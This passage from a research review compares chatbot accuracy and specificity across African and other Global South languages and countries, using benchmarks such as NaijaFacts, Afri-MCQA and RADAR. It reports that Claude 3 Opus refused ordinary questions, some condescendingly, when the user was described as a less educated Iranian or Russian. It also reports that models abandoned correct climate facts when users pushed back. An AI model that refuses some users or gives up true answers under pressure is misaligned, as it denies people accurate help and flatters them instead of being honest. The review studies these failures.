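| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Larger models did better, but even the best one made errors in Icelandic 18 times as often as in English. Some of that difference may come from the graders. Thoresen and Smart trained a small classifier for each language on correct answers and on wrong ones that GPT-5-mini had written, and they warn that the classifiers may raise more false alarms in languages with less text. On its own test data, the Danish classifier mislabelled about 10% of word pieces. That is more than the 7–8% it flagged as unsupported in the four larger models' answers, though some of those mistakes were missed errors rather than false alarms.

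Both tests show more errors in languages with less text online, but their percentages can't be applied to Hausa or Bengali. The climate report measured whether answers about the world were true, while Thoresen and Smart measured whether answers were faithful to a passage, so the Icelandic figure of 18% can't be compared with the Swahili figure of 21.7%.

### What translation does to the questions

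A translation mistake makes a language look harder for models than it is. Aggarwal and colleagues print a sample question in French that asks which country "Sourate" is in. They meant the Indian city of Surat, which is *Surate* in French, but a *sourate* is a chapter of the Quran. The model answered that Sourate is a city in Algeria, and the LLM judge marked it wrong. The researchers had run the questions through Google Translate and checked every translation by hand, yet they missed this mistake even in French, a language with plenty of available checkers. Nepali and Swahili questions could easily contain more mistakes.

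Another of their examples shows a real weakness in a model. Asked in English, Llama-3-70B put Dijon in France and named its region. Asked in Hindi, it misread the city's name as "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil. The model had the fact but could not connect it to the Hindi spelling, so a Hindi speaker who typed the name that way would get the same wrong answer. Both cases appear in an error rate as a language effect, and only someone who reads the language can tell them apart.

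Translation can also distort the grading. Shafayat and colleagues avoided Google Translate because it sometimes changed a person's gender partway through a biography. On texts with known scores, GPT-3.5's translations shifted the score by an average of 0.004. Google's shifted it by an average of 0.038, more than the gap between Africa and the Americas in the study's main results.

Even a perfectly translated question may mean little to the people who speak the language. The conversations that Das, Hasan and colleagues used were originally in English. One opens with an offer to sell marijuana, and Gemma-2 replied in Hindi that it is not allowed to use intoxicants. The climate questions are more useful, but they come from textbooks. A Tanzanian farmer is more likely to ask when the rains will start in Dodoma, which no translated textbook question tests.

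Instead of translating questions, researchers can have speakers of each language write them, as in *Afri-MCQA*. The questions then differ between languages, so a low score could come from the language or from the subject. Translated questions are better for isolating the effect of language, but locally written ones are closer to what people want to know.

### The same English question from different users

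Many people in the Global South use chatbots in English, which avoids the problem of translation. But a chatbot may still learn where they come from, for instance through a memory feature that stores personal details between conversations. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether such details change the answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

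The researchers put a short first-person biography before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. To vary education and English, they had GPT-4 write biographies of people who were "very educated" or "very uneducated", some of whom also spoke poor English. To vary country, they took real biographies of PhD students from university websites, removed identifying details and rewrote them to describe people from the United States, Iran and China, with a man's and a woman's version of each. They then used GPT-4 to write less educated counterparts.

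In one experiment, they paired biographies that differed only in education. Accuracy on the science questions was as follows:

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

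Claude 3 Opus scored 26 points lower when the user was described as an Iranian with little education, while GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every invented biography, including the educated American's, so the user being foreign or poorly educated can't explain its drop. With the real PhD students' biographies, it scored 89–91% for all three countries, about the same as with no biography. Something else in the wording of a biography can therefore lower this small model's score by 20 points.

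The gap in Claude's accuracy between nationalities was smaller but remained with the other set of less educated biographies. Claude scored about 92% for Americans, 84% for Chinese users and 80% for Iranians, while GPT-4's accuracy fell by only two or three points for any of these groups. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians but slightly better than its baseline for Chinese users on TruthfulQA, so foreign origin alone did not always lower accuracy.

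Poor English lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in all three models, and the largest drops came when the user also had little education. MIT News' *Study*, the university's own account, is too broad in reporting significant drops for these users across all three models and both sets of questions. GPT-4's drops on the science questions were not statistically significant in the main education experiment, and Llama 3 scored higher on TruthfulQA with the less educated Iranian user's biography (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%).

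Refusals account for some of Claude's lost accuracy, because they do not count as correct answers. Claude declined almost 11% of questions from less educated users with poor English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The rate stayed below 2% for the other two models. Among Claude's refusals to less educated users, 43.7% contained condescending or mocking language, and some imitated broken English. Claude also refused to answer questions on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for other users. Since the questions were all in English, neither missing knowledge nor the language of the question explains these refusals. Kabbara suggested to MIT News that training meant to prevent misinformation may have taught the model to withhold answers from some users.

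The study appeared in January 2026, but its models date from early 2024 and their developers have since replaced all of them, so its figures are a poor estimate of what today's chatbots do. The study also put a full paragraph of biography before every question, which, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, is more explicit than what most users reveal about themselves. None of the biographies described anyone from Africa or South Asia, so the results don't show how the models would have treated a Nigerian or a Bangladeshi.

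Newer models still change their answers to suit the user in at least one way. For the climate report, researchers disputed answers that 15 models had got right, first by disagreeing and then by claiming expertise or inventing evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers. According to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, about three times the difference between English and Swahili in the same report. About eight in ten of the reversals came at the first sign of disagreement.

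## Tests that vary the country and the language together

When a chatbot gets a Yorùbá question about Nigeria wrong, it may know too little about Nigeria (the knowledge effect), work less well in Yorùbá (the language effect), or both. If it answers the same question correctly in English, the language is the cause. If the English answer is also wrong, researchers learn little about the model's Yorùbá, because the model doesn't know the fact in English either. They then have to ask in Yorùbá about something the model does know, such as the United States. To measure both effects, researchers need to ask about every country in every language.

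### How NaijaFacts works

Afolabi and colleagues published such a test in November 2026. It has 100 questions about national population and health statistics, and the researchers built and ran it in five steps:

1. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote the questions and translated them into English.
2. The same people supplied the Nigerian answers from official statistics, mostly from the Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, a national household survey.
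3. The researchers replaced Nigeria with the United Kingdom and the United States in every question, or used the nearest equivalent where a swap made no sense. An AI research assistant found the British and American answers in official sources, and the question writers checked them.
4. Each model answered all 100 questions in five languages about three countries, which makes 1,500 answers. It had no web search, and it had to reply in the language of the question.
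5. Claude Opus 5 compared each answer with the official one and marked it correct or incorrect. It accepted rounding, so 89% passes for 88.9%.

Three of the eight models are American (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6), one is French (Mistral Large 3) and two are Chinese (Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5). The other two are small models with extra training in African languages. Average accuracy across all eight was as follows, with the share of the English score that remained in each language in brackets:

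| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17.5% (87%) | 44.9% (91%) | 44.2% (88%) |
| Hausa | 15.1% (75%) | 35.2% (72%) | 35.1% (70%) |
| Igbo | 13.2% (66%) | 34.2% (70%) | 33.5% (67%) |
| Yorùbá | 11.2% (56%) | 27.5% (56%) | 26.6% (53%) |

### How large each effect is

In English, the models correctly answered half of the questions about the United States and a fifth of those about Nigeria. This 30-point gap is the knowledge effect. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy on the Nigerian questions by 9 points, which is the language effect. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect dominates, since it is more than three times as large.

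That ratio depends on whether the country or the language changes first, and neither order is more correct. Scores on the American questions in English and the Nigerian questions in Yorùbá differ by 39 points. If the country changes first, the country accounts for 30 of those points and the language for 9. If the language changes first, the language accounts for 24 and the country for 15.

The proportional loss from asking in Yorùbá was similar for all three countries: 44% of the correct answers about Nigeria, 44% of those about the UK and 47% of those about the US. The models lost more points on the American questions mainly because they started with higher scores. In all five languages, the score on questions about Nigeria was 39–43% of the score on questions about the US. The effects of country and language therefore roughly multiply. Multiplying a score of 50% on questions about the US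 by 0.40 for Nigeria and 0.55 for Yorùbá gives 11%, which is what the models scored on questions about Nigeria in Yorùbá.

By this measure, the knowledge effect is still larger than the language effect, but not three times as large. Models give about 60% fewer correct answers when the questions are about Nigeria instead of the US. They give about 45% fewer when asked in Yorùbá, about a third fewer in Igbo, a little over a quarter fewer in Hausa and about a tenth fewer in Pidgin.

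The British and American scores were within about a point of each other in every language, although far more text online concerns the United States. Afolabi and colleagues take this to mean that a country's prominence online can't explain the Nigerian gap. The evidence for that is thin, because Britain is already one of the best documented countries, and extra text may make little difference beyond that level but a large difference for a country like Nigeria.

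### Strong models lose little to the language

The averages hide a sharp divide between the models. These are their scores on the Nigerian questions:

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 18% | 16% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
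| Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| N-ATLaS (8 billion) | 15% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| AfroLlama-V1 (8 billion) | 11% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 5% |

Each score rests on 100 questions, so a score of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and GPT-5.6's small lead in Igbo over English could be chance. The difference between the top three models and the rest is too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 answered questions about Britain and America almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, with an average change of between −6 and +3 points. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points on the same questions, about two thirds of their English scores.

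For users of the strongest models, the problem is therefore almost entirely that the models know less about some countries. The three American models scored 66–79% on the British and American questions in English and 28–29% on the Nigerian ones. For users of weaker models in Yorùbá, gaps in knowledge and difficulty with the language both reduce accuracy severely.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether models know an answer but can't write it in the language of the question, and found little evidence of this. When they kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English, average accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Pidgin and 1.9 for Yorùbá, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo.

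The researchers go further and conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá lacks the fact. Their own example contradicts this. One question was about the age range of the women interviewed in the 2024 survey, which was 15 to 49. All eight models answered correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. Four models therefore had the fact but failed in Yorùbá, either because they misunderstood the question or because they didn't link it to the fact. Even a model that fails in all five languages may have stored the figure without being able to recall it, which this test can't detect.

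### Models trained on Nigerian languages

Afolabi and colleagues included two models to see whether extra training in local languages helps. N-ATLaS, which Awarri Technologies developed with Nigerian government bodies, and Jacaranda Health's AfroLlama-V1 are both versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with added training in African languages. Neither did well on Nigerian facts. They lost 51% of their accuracy going from English to Yorùbá, about the same share as the six larger models (50%).

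The training did not consistently improve recall. N-ATLaS had about 200,000 training examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and its developers' human graders rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. Yet its lowest score was in Igbo, at 6%. A model can therefore write a language well and still get facts wrong in it. AfroLlama-V1's 0% in Igbo is less surprising, because its training did not cover the language.

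However, the study did not include the original Llama 3, so the effect of the extra training is unknown. Comparing N-ATLaS with models dozens of times its size makes it look worse than it is. It matched Kimi K2.5 in English and scored higher than Mistral Large 3, which has about 84 times as many parameters, in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Its leads over Mistral Large 3 were only four to six questions per language, but they are consistent with the training having helped.

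### All 54 African countries

To check whether Nigeria is unusual, Afolabi and colleagues wrote 118–125 English questions about each African country, 6,689 in total, and put them to Claude Opus 5. A program fetched the statistical answers directly from databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys. The model's accuracy depended almost entirely on the kind of question:

| Subject | Questions | Correct |
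|---|---|---|
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

Accuracy by country ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. The ranking doesn't follow wealth or size, since Guinea (52.8%) scored above both South Africa (46.8%) and Nigeria (36.0%). These totals overstate the model's accuracy on statistics, because about 25 of each country's questions concern culture and politics, and it got nearly all of those right. If that holds for Chad and Morocco, the model answered only about a tenth of Chad's statistical questions correctly and about half of Morocco's.

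The high scores on culture and politics also offer little reassurance, because the questions cover well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. A test on which a model scores 96% can't show which countries it knows less well.

### A weakness with numbers, or with Africa?

Models are bad at recalling statistics about rich places too. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 11 models on 14,782 questions about 526 counties in the United States. Some questions ask for a statistic, such as a county's median household income, and an answer has to be within 2% of the true value. Others ask about local events and customs, based on local newspapers and Reddit forums. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both kinds, scoring 12.8% on the statistics and 52.5% on the events and customs.

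Afolabi and colleagues cite this study for the same contrast, but the figures they quote, 56.8% and 15.5%, come from runs with web search. Search helped less than the abstract of *LOCALBENCH* suggests. The 13.6-point gain reported there for Gemini is the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Adding search to Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its score by 4.3 points on the stories and not at all on the numbers.

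Models also do far worse on numbers than on stories when asked about American counties, so the gap between 96% on culture and 26% on statistics in the 54-country test is not in itself a sign that they neglect Africa. That test includes no rich country, so it can't measure a knowledge effect. The comparison between Nigeria, Britain and America can, because it uses statistical questions for all three countries. A general weakness with numbers would lower all three scores, so it wouldn't explain the 30-point gap.

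### Weak points in NaijaFacts

The Nigerian questions draw on very few sources, and the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey supplies 81 of the 100 answers. Its final report appeared in 2025. AfroLlama-V1 dates from 2024, so its training data could not have included that report, and the tested version of Qwen3 dates from July 2025. The British and American answers are also recent, but they come from more publications, including censuses from 2020 and 2021 that have been available for training longer. Part of the gap could therefore come from when the sources were published.

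Afolabi and colleagues reply that the age of the data makes no difference, because the models scored 9.2% on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census and 8.6% on those from the 2024 survey. But only three questions concern the 2006 census. Eight models answered them in five languages, and 11 of the 120 answers were correct. One of the three asks how many population classifications the census used, and a model could give Nigeria's 2006 population correctly and still miss that. A better check would be to ask for the same indicators from the survey's 2013 and 2018 rounds. Timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, since Almeida and colleagues found gaps of up to 40 points on news events from before 2023.

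Eleven of the Nigerian questions ask about the statistical system, for example what the abbreviation TFR stands for. The models got 59.8% of these right, compared with less than a tenth of the questions about the survey's findings. The 11 questions account for over 40% of all the correct answers about Nigeria.

The answer to the same question can also be easier to guess for one country than for another. Nine of the American answers and eight of the British ones come from a programme that tracks access to water and sanitation. Nearly everyone in both countries has a basic water supply, so a guess close to 100% will often be right, but the same guess would be wrong for Nigeria. Even if every such answer were a lucky guess, this would explain less than a third of the 30-point gap.

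One LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, did all the marking. It is also one of the eight models tested, and the only one in the 54-country test. There is little room for favouritism because the answers are short and can be compared with an official figure. If the judge read Yorùbá badly, the language effect would look larger than it is, but the scores barely changed when the models answered in English, so this probably didn't happen much.

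Finally, the models answered from memory, while a chatbot with web search could open the survey report, which is freely available online.

### Afri-MCQA and the opposite conclusion

*Afri-MCQA* also tries to separate language from knowledge, and it concludes that language is the main limit. The researchers hired native speakers living in 12 African countries to write questions about local photographs in 15 languages, about 500 in each. A question might show a dish and ask what it is called. Every question exists in English and in the local language, and most exist as speech recordings in both. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and six small or medium-sized open-weight models from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family. The prompt named the country each question was about.

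To judge how well the models read each language, the researchers added two control tasks that have little to do with African culture. One, AfriXNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. The other, AfriMMLU, is a set of general knowledge questions. The table shows accuracy in English and then in the African languages:

| Model | AfriXNLI | AfriMMLU | Culture, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
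| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% → 76.3% | 94.0% → 83.5% | 78.7% → 76.3% |
| Gemma 3n (4B) | 78.3% → 51.2% | 62.2% → 37.6% | 55.2% → 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni (7B) | 81.1% → 34.3% | 73.8% → 36.1% | 49.8% → 31.3% |

The gap between English and the African languages was 11 to 47 points on the control tasks and 2 to 19 points on the cultural questions. The researchers call the smaller gap the "cultural knowledge gap" and conclude that language understanding is the main limitation.

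The label is wrong, because both numbers measure a language effect. Models lose the 2 to 19 points when the same cultural question is asked in the local language instead of English. To measure a knowledge effect, the researchers would have had to ask comparable questions about, say, French food and customs, which they didn't do. The test shows that language matters a great deal for some models, but it can't show that language matters more than knowledge. The researchers are more careful elsewhere. They acknowledge that a lack of cultural and visual knowledge may be important too, and scores on the control tasks were mostly poor predictors of scores on the cultural questions.

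*The Masked Advantage* (June 2026) proposes that a local language often gives a model better access to local knowledge, but that weak command of the language hides the benefit. The study estimates general language ability from questions unrelated to culture, then checks whether cultural questions follow the same pattern. By that reasoning, Gemini's losses of 11 points on general knowledge and 2 points on African culture suggest that asking in the local language helped it by about 8 points on culture.

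### Why the two studies disagree

Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to subject matter. They argue that models largely know everyday culture, so only the language can lower their scores, but that models mostly lack the official statistics to begin with. The *Afri-MCQA* results don't fit this explanation. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 37.8% of the questions right in English, so it clearly either did not know most of the answers or could not recognise what was in the photographs. The cultural questions in the 54-country test, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 96%, are much easier.

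The choice of models explains more of the difference between the two tests. On the open questions in *Afri-MCQA*, Gemini scored 38.4% in the African languages, slightly above its English score, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3n fell from 23.5% in English to 6.9%, a loss of about 70%. In the Nigerian test, too, the strongest models lost almost nothing when the language changed, and the weaker ones lost about two thirds of their score. Language looks like the main limit in *Afri-MCQA* because six of its seven models are small or medium-sized. The Nigerian test includes more large commercial models, so knowledge looks like the main limit there.

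Even Gemini's scores in some languages were much lower than its average. On the four-option questions, it stayed within 2 percentage points of its English score in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but in Sesotho, the main language of Lesotho, it fell from 87.6% to 65.4%.

The type of input also matters. A model that answers a question about a photograph has to recognise the object before it can recall anything about it, so a wrong answer does not always mean it lacks the fact. Speech adds another step. The open-weight models scored 2–5% on open questions spoken in an African language, and most of them could not transcribe the recordings or identify the language. According to MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), a news article from the Abu Dhabi university behind the project, Gemini identified the spoken language 96% of the time and the two Qwen models 2% and 4%.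 Random guessing among 15 languages would be right about 7% of the time. Failing to recognise speech is entirely a language problem, and the Nigerian test could not have detected it because it uses only text. Such failures matter in practice because many speakers of these languages read and write mainly in English or French, if at all.

### Exam questions in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues), a much larger test also from November 2026, supports the split between strong and weak models. It contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. The questions are in 91 languages, 32 of them African, and GPT-5.5 translated each one into English. On questions tied to a particular place, all four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 4 to 10 points higher in the original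 language. Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models scored higher in English, by up to 11 points.

The result for the commercial models seems to conflict with the Nigerian test, where Yorùbá questions about Nigeria had the lowest scores. The likely reason is that Nigeria publishes its statistics in English, so little Yorùbá text contains them. Exam questions about local customs and history cover subjects that people do write about in the local language.

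Translation may also exaggerate the benefit of the original language. The largest subject in the collection is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Igbo spelling may make no sense in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) used human translators for *MultiLoKo*, a similar test in 31 languages. They also found that the question's language had a substantial effect. For the best models, replacing locally written questions with ones translated from English could change the score by more than 20 points.

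Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models appear to lack altogether. They counted a question as "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together did no better than chance on it both in English and in the original language. This was true of 13.6% of all questions about local facts, 30.0% of those from Nigeria and 34.2% of those from Ghana. They warn against ranking countries by their scores, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty from country to country.

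Some of the dark questions may be faulty. Models did significantly worse than chance on 15.9% of the Nigerian questions, which is more than half of the dark ones, so many models must have chosen the same wrong option. A tempting wrong option could cause that, but so could a mistake in the answer key. The low scores in some languages also look more like a problem with the questions than a lack of knowledge. Galician is close to Portuguese and should be easy for large models, but the best score was 31.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. In Oromo, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 23.3%, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75.8% of the Oromo questions in *Afri-MCQA* right.

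### Models that nobody has tested this way

NaijaFacts includes no Google model, so nobody has run the full comparison of countries and languages on Gemini, the model whose accuracy dropped least when the language changed in *Afri-MCQA*. None of these studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The 54-country results cover only Claude Opus 5 in English, and there is no matching test for South Asia or Latin America. The Nigerian results suggest that the language of the question will reduce newer models' accuracy less, since it already has little effect on the best ones. It is much harder to predict whether newer models will also know more Nigerian statistics, because no model in the test scored above 31%.

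## Studies of open-ended answers: generic advice and missing institutions

Many everyday questions, such as what to see in Kano or how to prepare for a job in Accra, have no single right answer, as a question about Nigeria's fertility rate does. A model can answer them without making a false statement and still give advice that would fit almost any city. Researchers therefore mostly measure how specific the answers are.

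### How to measure whether an answer is generic

In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) used measures that a computer can apply to hundreds of thousands of answers. People who know each place would be better judges, but they are hard to recruit for every region of the world.

The main measure is how rarely an answer's words occur in answers about other places. In its usual form, which the researchers modified slightly, the rarity of a word is

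rarity = ln(number of places / number of places whose answers contain the word)

An answer's score is the average rarity of its words, and a word is rarer if it appears in the model's answers about fewer places. Suppose a model has written about 4,000 places. If "market" appears in its answers about 3,000 of them, the word's rarity is ln(4,000 / 3,000) = 0.29. If "dosa", a South Indian pancake, appears in its answers about 20, the word's rarity is ln(4,000 / 20) = 5.3. "Explore the local market" therefore scores low, and advice on where to eat a dosa scores high. Several West African countries share jollof rice, so mentioning it raises the score of an answer about Ghana less than it would if only Ghanaians ate it.

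The researchers also counted the places each answer named, using a program that tags towns, natural features and buildings. For travel requests, they recorded how often a model replied that it didn't know the place or that the place wasn't known as a travel destination. This measure combines admissions of ignorance with claims about the place that may be false.

### Travel advice and stories about 190 countries

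Bhagat and colleagues tested GPT-4, two Mistral models and two Llama 3 models, all from 2023 or 2024. They drew up to 25 towns and villages per country from a database of about 150,000, which gave them some 4,000 places, and repeated the draw three times. For each place, they asked for travel recommendations and stories, with prompts such as "Write a story of a family from [place]". In total, they made about 100,000 travel requests and 200,000 story requests.

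Travel advice for Sub-Saharan Africa was 37–43% less distinctive than advice for North America, depending on the model. Stories set in North America named about twice as many places. GPT-4, which labelled the emotions in the stories, identified hardship in 47% of those about Sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those about North America.

The table shows how closely each measure followed a country's income and the frequency of the country's name in the Pile, an open collection of training text. Each range covers the five models.

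| Measure | Correlation with GDP per person | Correlation with mentions in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Word rarity, travel advice | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Word rarity, stories | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Named places, travel advice | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Named places, stories | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Hardship, stories | −0.38 to −0.54 | −0.13 to −0.20 |

These links are modest. A correlation of 0.39 means that income accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. Word rarity correlated more strongly with mentions in the Pile than with income in every model, and answers about India, which is fairly poor but much written about, were consistently among the most distinctive. Hardship correlated much more strongly with income than with mentions. Generic advice therefore seems to be linked to a shortage of text about a country, while gloomy stories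 seem to be linked to its poverty.

Larger models did no better. The regional gap in travel advice was 42% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 39% for the 70-billion one, and GPT-4 had the largest gap. GPT-4 was more likely to say it didn't know a place, or that the place wasn't known for trips, when the country was poor (a correlation of −0.37 with income). But these replies had almost no relation to mentions in the Pile (−0.04), so they probably weren't a reliable sign of missing knowledge. The Llama 3 models did not systematically decline such requests, so users get no warning that the advice is thin.

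Vocabulary showed the opposite pattern. In four of the five models, travel advice about poorer countries had a significantly higher ratio of different words to total words than advice about richer countries, so a more varied vocabulary evidently does not mean more local detail.

### Universities that models recommend

When users ask for a recommendation without naming a place, a model can leave out a whole country's institutions. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to each recommend three universities for a master's degree to 360 invented students. The students covered every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. The researchers ran each request ten times.

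Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. Gemma 7B named universities in only 22 countries and Mistral 7B in 27, although the world ranking the researchers used covers more than 120. These two models therefore named no university in most developing countries. Llama 3.1 8B named universities in about 60 countries.

The researchers also scored how well each model represented each country, and all three models scored zero for India and Brazil. A model can score zero even if it names some of a country's universities, because the score is the square root of the product of two parts: how many of the country's ranked universities the model named, and how high those universities stand within the country. Llama named one of India's 46 ranked universities, presumably one at the bottom of the Indian list. It named both of Nigeria's ranked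 universities, but mostly the lower-ranked one, and scored 0.29, compared with 0.95 for the UK.

Some of the other results are hard to believe. When the researchers added a request for universities that were accessible from the student's region, South Africa's score fell to zero in all three models, from between 0.84 and 0.92. Llama's scores for Germany, Italy and Japan also fell to zero. The data may be faulty, because three recommendations for each of 3,600 requests would make 10,800, but the paper lists 26,794 for Llama. The paper also supports its method by citing a work by "Jane Doe and John Smith", which look like placeholder names.

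Even if the counts are right, a model may leave out Indian universities because it favors famous foreign ones, not because it lacks information about them. Larger commercial chatbots show a similar preference. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that American entities filled more than half of the top five places in GPT's and Gemini's recommendations on every topic except smartphones. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each ranked the United States first more often than any other travel destination.

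### Career advice for ten African countries

A more direct test is to name the country in the question and check whether the answer mentions anything from it. In April 2025, Eze, Lunn and Berhane asked six chatbots how students should prepare for an entry-level computing job in each of ten African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and Egypt, and collected 60 answers (*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, 2025).

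An answer could earn up to four points, one each for mentioning the local technology industry, language or culture, a national policy, and a local institution or training programme. Mentions had to be specific, so "Nigeria's NITDA guidelines" (NITDA is the country's information technology agency) earned a point but advice to "be aware of local regulations" did not.

The answers earned 85 of the 240 possible points, or 35.4%. Llama 3 scored 27 out of 40, DeepSeek 20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16, GPT-4 13, Gemini 9 and Mistral 0. The paper reports both 15 and 32 as the number of answers with no local content, but only 15 is consistent with its scores for each model. The researchers also gave each chatbot an overall rating that weighted technical coverage most heavily. Mistral and GPT-4 both received 3.90 out of 5, so an overall rating can hide a complete absence of local detail.

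The test included no rich country, so it can't show that a Kenyan student gets more generic advice than a Canadian one. The prompt also asked about "LLM skills", which probably explains why AI came up three times as often as any other skill. An answer could earn a point for outdated information. Llama's answer for Tunisia got full marks partly for advising students to follow the "Digital Tunisia 2020" strategy, five years after its target date.

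### Recent models on public services and laws

All the models in the travel, university and career studies are old. The broadest study of newer ones is by three World Bank researchers, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek on 20 public services in 166 countries. They told each model which country the user lived in, then asked in English a question such as "How do I renew my ID?", followed by questions about a website and a detail such as how long the process takes.

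Gemini and DeepSeek scored the answers, though never their own. They gave up to three points each for specificity, depth and verifiability (whether the answer rests on official sources that a user can check), and one more for being open about uncertainty. Verifiability averaged 2.04 for high-income countries and 1.04 for low-income ones. The two groups were within 0.40 points of each other on every other criterion. Jordan and colleagues conclude that these models give specific answers about almost every country, but direct users in poorer ones to wrong or dead web addresses.

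If so, vagueness is no longer the main problem with the better models. But the finding on specificity is weaker than the one on sources. The two judges agreed less on specificity (0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on verifiability (0.61), and less still on depth (0.27). Nobody checked whether the details were true, so an invented fee or waiting time in Chad could count as specific. According to the paper, a judge can assess verifiability from the response itself, so a low score may mean that an answer gave no official link rather than a dead one.

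The gap between rich and poor countries also varied by service. It was 2.90 points on the full ten-point scale for booking a doctor's appointment and 1.18 for filing income tax. The researchers suggest that tax procedures are fairly standard and well documented, while many countries have no single website for booking a doctor. In those countries, a low score partly reflects what the government has put online.

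These models were told where the user lived, but people often leave that out. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 60 short prompts about subjects such as tax and labour law. None of the prompts named a country. A human annotator recorded which country's rules each answer used, and labelled an answer "generic" if it didn't point to any country, for example if it explained that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates.

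In response to English prompts, the four American models used US rules in 29% of answers, compared several countries in 35% and gave generic advice in 35%. When the researchers told all seven models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used US rules. English is an official language in Ghana, Kenya and India, so users there could easily get answers based on US law if they don't name their country. A generic answer would be safer for them, and asking where they live would be better still. The study covered only English and Chinese, and its prompts were phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", which are vaguer than most real questions.

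Another way to grade open answers is to list the facts that a complete answer must contain. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) does this for 300 questions on Indian constitutional law, history, health policy, farm support and state government. Each question has four criteria, and an LLM judge marks the answer against them. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, scored highest, at 60.0%. This method penalises both vague and wrong answers, but someone has to write the criteria for every question.

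### Generic, stereotyped and false answers

Generic answers are easy to confuse with stereotyped ones. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), a study of image generators, calls any narrow portrayal of a culture "flattening". Flattening becomes stereotyping only when it reduces the culture to a fixed set of stereotypical descriptions. Three invented sentences of travel advice for Tamberu, the made-up district from the hospital example, show how the measures treat each kind of answer:

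| Advice | Problem | Word rarity | Named places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the market and try the local food. | Generic | Low | 0 |
| Meet villagers who walk for hours to fetch water and still greet you with a smile. | Stereotyped | Low to middling | 0 |
| Spend a morning at the Tamberu Royal Museum. (There is no such museum.) | False | High | 1 |

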